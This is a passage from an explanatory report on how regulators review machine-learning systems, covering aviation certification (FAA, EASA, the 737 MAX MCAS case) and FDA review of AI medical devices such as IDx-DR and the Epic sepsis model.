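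The joint industry standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late as well. A committee began work on it in 2019. In August 2025, its two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A companion document on use cases has slipped to June 2027.

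The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the two main regulators both have concerns about it. EASA worries it may arrive too late for the European rules, and the FAA thinks it focuses too much on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished model.

### The FAA's approach and what regulators have approved

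The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. When a company proposes something that existing rules do not cover, the company and the FAA agree on what evidence is acceptable and record the agreement in an "issue paper". The FAA wants to start with low-criticality functions and expand as it gains confidence.

The best-documented case is a function from Collins Aerospace that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function, which the pilot can ignore. Collins described the network, the conditions it was intended for, its training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how the company could show compliance.

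This was a sensible first case, but an unusually easy one, because engineers can compare the network's suggestions with the results of an existing conventional calculation as often as they like. They can't do the same for a network that finds the runway in a photograph, because no conventional calculation can locate it.

For each learned system, the FAA expects the developer to set requirements for six characteristics of the finished model and show that it meets them:

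- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

A non-specialist would probably find EASA's process records easier to follow, but passengers depend on the finished model. A reviewer who had to choose one kind of evidence should prefer the FAA's, but still ask for enough process records to know that the test was fair.

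After regulators agree on a certification method, companies still have to get a product certified, and they have been optimistic about how long that takes. According to Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, the Swiss company Daedalean expected in 2024 that PilotEye, a camera system that uses a neural network to detect objects, would be certified by early 2025. At the Paris air show in June 2025, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told the journalist Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with both EASA and the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. There seems to be no public confirmation that any of these products has been certified.

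Aviation's safety record therefore supports the parts of its method that long predate machine learning, such as requiring more evidence where failure would do more harm. It does not yet show that the new objectives work. Showing that would take years of flying with certified models, including some cases where the objectives prevented a failure or missed one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading led flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was conventional software, not machine learning. It followed rules written by engineers, and a reviewer could have traced those rules to the code. The case is useful as evidence about reviewers, who were experienced and dealing with familiar technology.

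Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a limited addition to an existing system. It would act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing this change. FAA flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots would need said they did not.

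The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, had reviewed the same documents in 2019 and found that they never presented MCAS as one complete function, so FAA specialists saw only parts of it. The FAA knew too little about MCAS and was not involved enough to independently assess whether Boeing's work on it was adequate.

Some of the missing information was about how pilots reacted to MCAS. According to the 2020 report of the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the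 agency.

Those employees had this role because the FAA lets a company's own staff carry out some of its review tasks, an arrangement called delegation. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. The international panel reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised staff, and in 2021 the inspector general concluded that the arrangement did not ensure they were independent enough. These are familiar routes to regulatory capture, but an FAA engineer with no ties to Boeing would also have struggled to object to a change that nobody had mentioned.

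A reviewer can ask which document describes a function from start to finish, or what has changed since the last safety assessment, without understanding flight controls. Boeing might have answered these questions badly, but a written answer would still have given the FAA's engineers something to check. The questions do look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time.

The second question is even more important for machine learning. The change to MCAS replaced 0.6 with 2.5 in a specification, and any engineer who saw both numbers would have noticed. When a developer retrains a model, many weights change and none of them shows how the model's behaviour has changed, so the reviewer has to see the new version tested.

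Congress reformed delegation in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Among other things, the act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency more control over who acts for it inside companies, and prohibits interference with those people's work. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* describes a revised delegation order that formally implements the provisions on overseeing these employees and prohibiting interference. The agency published the order in the past fiscal year, more than three years after the act.

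In January 2024, before that revision, a panel covering an unused door blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. The failure was in manufacturing, so a better design review would not have prevented it. The FAA has since drafted and is testing changes to how it oversees manufacturers.

Delegation continued after the reforms. At the end of 2025, 63 organisations held this authority for aircraft certification, and the FAA could not do all their work itself.

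### Whether the FAA has enough engineers

The FAA lost 91 aviation safety engineers in fiscal 2025, about one in eight, and hired 60, which left it with 728, according to Ryan in *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. These engineers evaluate designs, so they would review most learned functions.

The agency planned to hire 90 in fiscal 2026 and expects to have 810 by 2035. That forecast depends on keeping more of them. It assumes an average of 75 new engineers and 66 departures a year. If the FAA hired as planned but kept losing 91 a year, it would have about

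$$728 + 10 \times (75 - 91) = 568$$

engineers by 2035, nearly a third fewer than it expects. One bad year does not make a trend, but the plan itself describes strong competition for engineers from private industry.

Headcount is also a poor measure of what those engineers know. The FAA lists machine learning and neural networks among the technologies that pose staffing challenges, but it sets no separate hiring target for people who understand them. The average employee of its aviation safety organisation is 54 and joined at 46. Many employees must have finished their formal education before neural networks became common in industry, so much of what they know about them would have to come from later training.

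The FAA may not know how large the gap is. GAO, which investigates for Congress, reported in *Aviation Safety* (2020) that local FAA managers judged whether their own staff had the right skills, but nobody regularly assessed skill gaps across the whole workforce. The FAA also did not regularly check whether its training courses, taken together, taught what inspectors and engineers needed. GAO recommended that the FAA do both regularly, and the FAA agreed.

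Both recommendations were still open in December 2025. The service that employs most of the inspectors had begun to act on them and expected to finish its first review of the training by the end of fiscal 2026. GAO was still waiting for the Aircraft Certification Service to report on a similar process for its engineers. The hospital's one-page skills matrix would show how many of the 728 could find a flight that appeared in both the training and the test data, though it would be a crude tool for an agency of this size.

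## What medical device review shows

Medical device regulators have approved far more machine learning than aviation regulators, who have approved too little for anyone to judge their new objectives by results yet. The FDA authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and had authorised about 1,450 by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Hospitals use these products on patients, so outsiders can compare what reviewers asked for with what happened later.

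### The FDA's three routes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a similar device is already on sale. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), a brief for a Washington think tank, compares the routes roughly as follows.

| Route | Which devices use it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on sale | That the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one, often without a clinical trial |
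| De Novo classification | Low- or moderate-risk devices with no earlier equivalent | That the device itself is safe and effective. The FDA also sets rules, called special controls, for all later devices of that type |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices, such as those that keep patients alive | Strong clinical evidence, which the FDA reviews in depth |

Almost all AI-enabled devices have taken the 510(k) route, in which the maker names an earlier device, known as the predicate, and compares the two devices' intended use, technology and test results. The scan tool's maker could choose one of the brain-bleed tools already on sale, run its own software on stored scans that radiologists had labelled, and show that it performed about as well as the predicate. The maker could get most of its evidence from old scans and recruit no new patients.

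This is reasonable if the predicate was well tested and the new device really is similar. But the predicate may itself have reached the market through a comparison with something older. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in the evidence can pass down such chains. Performance could slip too. Suppose reviewers accepted any tool whose sensitivity was no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. If the first tool caught 92% of bleeds, the tool $k$ generations later could catch as little as

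$$s_k = 0.92 - 0.02k$$

After five generations the figure is 82%, which is below the hospital's limit, even though every comparison was fair. The two-point allowance is invented for this example, and a fixed minimum would stop the decline. A hospital should therefore ask for the tool's own results, not just evidence that it matches a competitor.

The special controls can provide some of that protection. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a November 2026 analysis, traces a large share of later clearances to a few De Novo decisions. If the FDA requires clinical data in one of those decisions, every later device of that type must supply them too.

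### Approving updates in advance

A maker that significantly changes its device usually has to file again, which suits a hip implant better than software. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the scan company could not use a plan to turn its triage tool into a diagnostic tool.

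If a company plans to retrain its model every year on images from new scanners, a reviewer without machine learning training can check that the plan includes a pass mark and a procedure for versions that fail. The reviewer can also ask whether the company will use fresh test scans every year, since repeated use makes a test set less reliable. A specialist would have to judge whether the retraining method is sound.

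### IDx-DR, a well-specified approval

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test later. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in April 2018. It became the first AI system in any field of medicine allowed to make a recommendation without a doctor interpreting the images.

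The FDA's summary, which Innolitics reproduces, defines the software's intended use narrowly and clearly. The software is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, it detects only disease that is "more than mild", and it works only with photographs from one model of camera. Anyone who gets no result even after eye drops to widen the pupils should see a specialist.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the main evidence. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider and better pictures of the same eyes, and three experienced readers graded those pictures without seeing the software's output.

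Of the 819 people with usable results from both, 198 had the disease, and the software found 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra people with high blood sugar, and after adjusting for this they reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The targets agreed beforehand were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

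The specificity passes easily. The sensitivity is less clear, because its 95% interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, which supports a claim of "probably above 82%" but not "above 85%", the target. To pass the hospital's stricter rule, which applies the target to the worse end of the interval, the software would have had to find 179 of the 198 cases. The trial formally tested whether sensitivity was above 75%, and 85% was the level the researchers hoped to see. Abràmoff and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as exceeding the superiority endpoints of 85% and 82.5%. A statistician could find this difference in the methods section without knowing anything about the model. It does not make the approval wrong, since the FDA also weighed the benefit of reaching people who skip their eye examinations.

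Most of the other important questions also needed no machine learning knowledge.

| Question | Who could judge it | What the documents show |
|---|---|---|
| Do the participants resemble future patients? | A family doctor | They came from ordinary clinics, but people with blurred vision or known eye disease could not take part |
| Are the "right answers" reliable? | An eye specialist | Three readers graded better photographs than the software received |
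| What happened to people without usable results? | Any careful reader | Of 892 who finished, 40 had no grading and the software rejected the photographs of 33 |
| How bad could the missing gradings be? | A statistician | If the software was wrong about all 40, sensitivity falls to 80.7% |
| Could the company have changed the software midway? | Any careful reader | An outside firm locked it and kept the company away from it and the results |
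| Why might the model fail on an unusual eye? | A machine learning specialist | The trial measures errors but does not explain them |

Ten of the 33 people whose photographs the software rejected had the disease. These exclusions are less troubling than the scan company's ten unreadable scans, because under the instructions, patients whose photographs are rejected are referred to a specialist. One paragraph of the FDA's summary lists 40 exclusions for missing gradings and 33 for rejected photographs, while another lists 35 and 38. The error hardly affects the result, but anyone who checks the numbers can catch it.

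The company paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was one of its directors and shareholders. The outside firm controlled the software and data, which made it harder for these financial interests to affect the result. The trial was also worth its cost, because an almost identical version of the software had shown a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to novice photographers, less selected patients and a stricter standard for the correct answer. If the FDA had accepted the laboratory result, doctors would have expected the software to miss 3 in 100 cases instead of about 13.

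IDx-DR then became a predicate, a device to which later ones can be compared when seeking clearance. The FDA cleared a competitor, AEYE-DS, in November 2022, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*. Comparison with IDx-DR was not enough on its own, because the special controls for this type of device require clinical data on sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions.

### The Epic sepsis model

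Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that used those records to warn hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, which the FDA had not cleared. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from the FDA's authority if it meets certain conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the reasons for its advice.

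Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records and published the results in 2021. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| | Epic's figures | Michigan's validation |
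|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | – | 33% |
| Patients who triggered an alert | – | 18% |
| Share of alerts that were right | – | 12% |

HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the test covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, so chance cannot explain the gap. Much of the gap probably came from different definitions of a right answer. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic built the model to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and ignored scores produced after a doctor had acted. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which is a form of leakage because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

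A clinician could have found that problem by reading a list of the inputs. Most of the hospitals had no such list or did not act on it, and no regulator had asked for one. A 510(k) review might not have caught the fault, since the system might have been cleared by comparison with an equally weak predicate. A trial like IDx-DR's would very probably have exposed it.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it beat the old version at every site.

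That is an improvement, but most alerts are still false. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises ignoring scores that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught there from 60% to about 42%, although no warning system could have done much for people who arrived already ill.

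As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one. Publishing a bad result evidently did not get the old model switched off. In January 2026, the FDA exempted some additional decision support tools from device regulation, according to MedTech Dive. A hospital therefore has to ask whether anyone outside the company has reviewed a tool, rather than assume so.

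### How much evidence authorised devices had

IDx-DR had better evidence than many devices the FDA has authorised. Researchers at the University of North Carolina examined 521 AI-enabled devices authorised between 1995 and 2022 and found no published clinical validation data for 226 (43%), according to MedTech Dive. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that 144 were validated on past data and 148 on newly collected data, while 22 had a randomised trial.

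Abulibdeh and colleagues applied a much stricter standard. Among 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025, they linked 34 to registered trials and only three to a trial that measured something patients would notice, such as survival or serious illness. Their count of trials is probably too low, because they looked for registration links in the FDA's summaries, and a company can run a trial that isn't linked there. Survival is also a hard standard for a tool that only reorders a reading list, so a sensible test of the scan tool would measure waiting times first.

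The FDA may have seen more evidence than either count reflects, since companies send it material that it does not publish. Unpublished evidence is of limited use to a hospital, though, because the hospital knows that the FDA was satisfied but cannot check whether the test patients resembled its own.

### What recalls reveal

If reviewers approve bad devices because they accept weak evidence, devices without clinical validation should have more problems later. Two teams have looked for this pattern in recall records.

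Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 950 devices. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) a total of 182 times. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the numbers, but did not identify an error.

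Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted 43 recalled devices among 903 in a more cautious follow-up, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

| Group of devices | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without a clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
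| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The last two rows show a larger difference than the first two, which on their own look like strong support for requiring clinical studies. A scanner with AI inside can be recalled because of a faulty cable, which is unrelated to how anyone tested the model. After adjusting for this and many other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. Both estimates are so uncertain that the true difference could be zero. Clinical validation probably helps, but these data cannot establish by how much.

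Recalls are a poor measure of review quality because a recall requires both a fault and someone who notices it. Suppose 10% of one group of products are faulty and users notice 30% of the faults, while 5% of a second group are faulty and users notice 80%. If every noticed fault leads to a recall, the recall rates will be 3% and 4%, so the group with fewer faulty products will look worse. A tool that misses bleeds may never be recalled if no hospital counts the missed bleeds. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and newer devices had had less time to fail. The records also do not cover products that the FDA turned away, which may be where review did the most good.

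### PIP and the certifier that read the files

In the EU, notified bodies do much of the work that FDA examiners do in the United States, although device makers choose and pay them. The worst known failure of this system involved breast implants, not machine learning. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide, and for years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file.

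TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 its auditors visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. They never tested an implant or examined the business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel. Staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors came. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

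The courts took more than a decade to decide who was responsible.

| Year | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Criminal court in Marseille | Convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four colleagues of fraud, and sentenced Mas to four years in prison |
| 2017 | Court of Justice of the EU | Held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on signs that a device might break the rules |
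| 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | Rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland |
| 2020 | German Federal Court of Justice | Accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable, and sent an insurer's claim back to a lower court |
| 2021 | Court of Appeal in Paris | Found TÜV Rheinland negligent |

PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and the Marseille court treated the certifier as a victim of the fraud. But a certifier is easy to deceive if it looks only at what the company has prepared for it. Even competent auditors would have missed the fraud by reading the file, because the file described a good implant. The EU's newer device rules require surprise audits at least once every five years and, for many devices, tests on samples.

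A hospital can run a similar check on the scan tool much more cheaply. It can keep a set of past scans, record what the approved version does with each one, and run the set again after installation and at intervals. A fixed model should give the same results every time. If somebody has changed it in a way that alters 3% of its flags, 100 scans have a

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

chance of revealing at least one difference. Whoever runs the check needs no machine learning training, and should not tell the company which scans are in the set.

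### Fewer reviewers at the FDA

Review also depends on having enough experienced staff. The FDA lost more than 4,400 employees, about 21% of its workforce, between September 2024 and January 2026, according to MedTech Dive's *‘Cracks show’ as CDRH staff contend with heavy workloads*. Nobody has published a separate figure for the device centre. The employees dismissed in early 2025 included specialists in AI and digital health, some of whom the agency later reinstated. Other employees retired or moved to industry.

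The centre said it remained on course to meet its deadlines, and it authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, about as many as the year before. But the number of decisions doesn't measure how closely reviewers read the files. Lawyers for device makers told MedTech Dive that the letters explaining problems with an application had become less detailed, and that new reviewers sometimes took over midway and reversed their predecessors' positions. In one case, the agency changed its expectations for an AI product's performance a year after discussing them with the company. These lawyers represent companies that want faster approvals, so they have reason to complain, but an anonymous FDA reviewer also described teams that had lost their leaders.

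The health department said in 2026 that the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators. A former senior official estimates that a new reviewer takes two to three years to train, so people hired in 2026 may not be fully useful until 2028 or 2029. An AI assistant such as Elsa may save the remaining staff reading time, but it doesn't replace someone who remembers why the agency rejected a similar device five years ago.

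### Generative AI and the limits of sample testing

The FDA's usual method is to test a device on a representative sample of the inputs it will receive. This works for IDx-DR, which takes four photographs and gives one of three answers. A representative sample is much harder to assemble for generative AI, which can receive almost any request. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of June 2026, the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device.

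In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might review such devices. The agency concedes that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for this kind of testing to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It suggests an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, in which a device would first undergo standardised tests and its maker would then have to confirm its performance in clinical use. The FDA would assess the finished product, not the general-purpose model underneath it, and would consider how much the product does on its own and how serious a mistake could be.

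Testing the finished product is clearly right, because a hospital's patients will never encounter the underlying model by itself. The comparison with doctors is weaker. A medical exam samples a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners trust it partly because people who can answer hard questions rarely fail at easy ones. A language model might answer the hard questions and still fail at the easy ones. Members of the FDA's own advisory committee raised a similar concern in 2024, pointing out that AI systems do not reason like people. Assessing a language model would therefore have to rely more on supervised use than assessing a newly qualified doctor does.

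Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could be a fair exchange if hospitals count the errors and the FDA has the staff to act on them. Neither is safe to assume, given how long the first Epic model stayed in use and how many people the agency has lost.

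None of this is policy yet. The FDA took comments until 19 October, and its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a basis for discussion that proposes no changes and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The hospital's discharge letter chatbot might not come under these rules. According to Sandalow and colleagues, software that only transcribes clinical notes would probably fall outside the FDA's authority, but the agency could regulate the same software if it began suggesting diagnoses or treatments. Before buying the chatbot, the hospital should ask the company whether it only transcribes notes or also suggests diagnoses or treatments, and then check a few hundred drafts for advice that no doctor had given.
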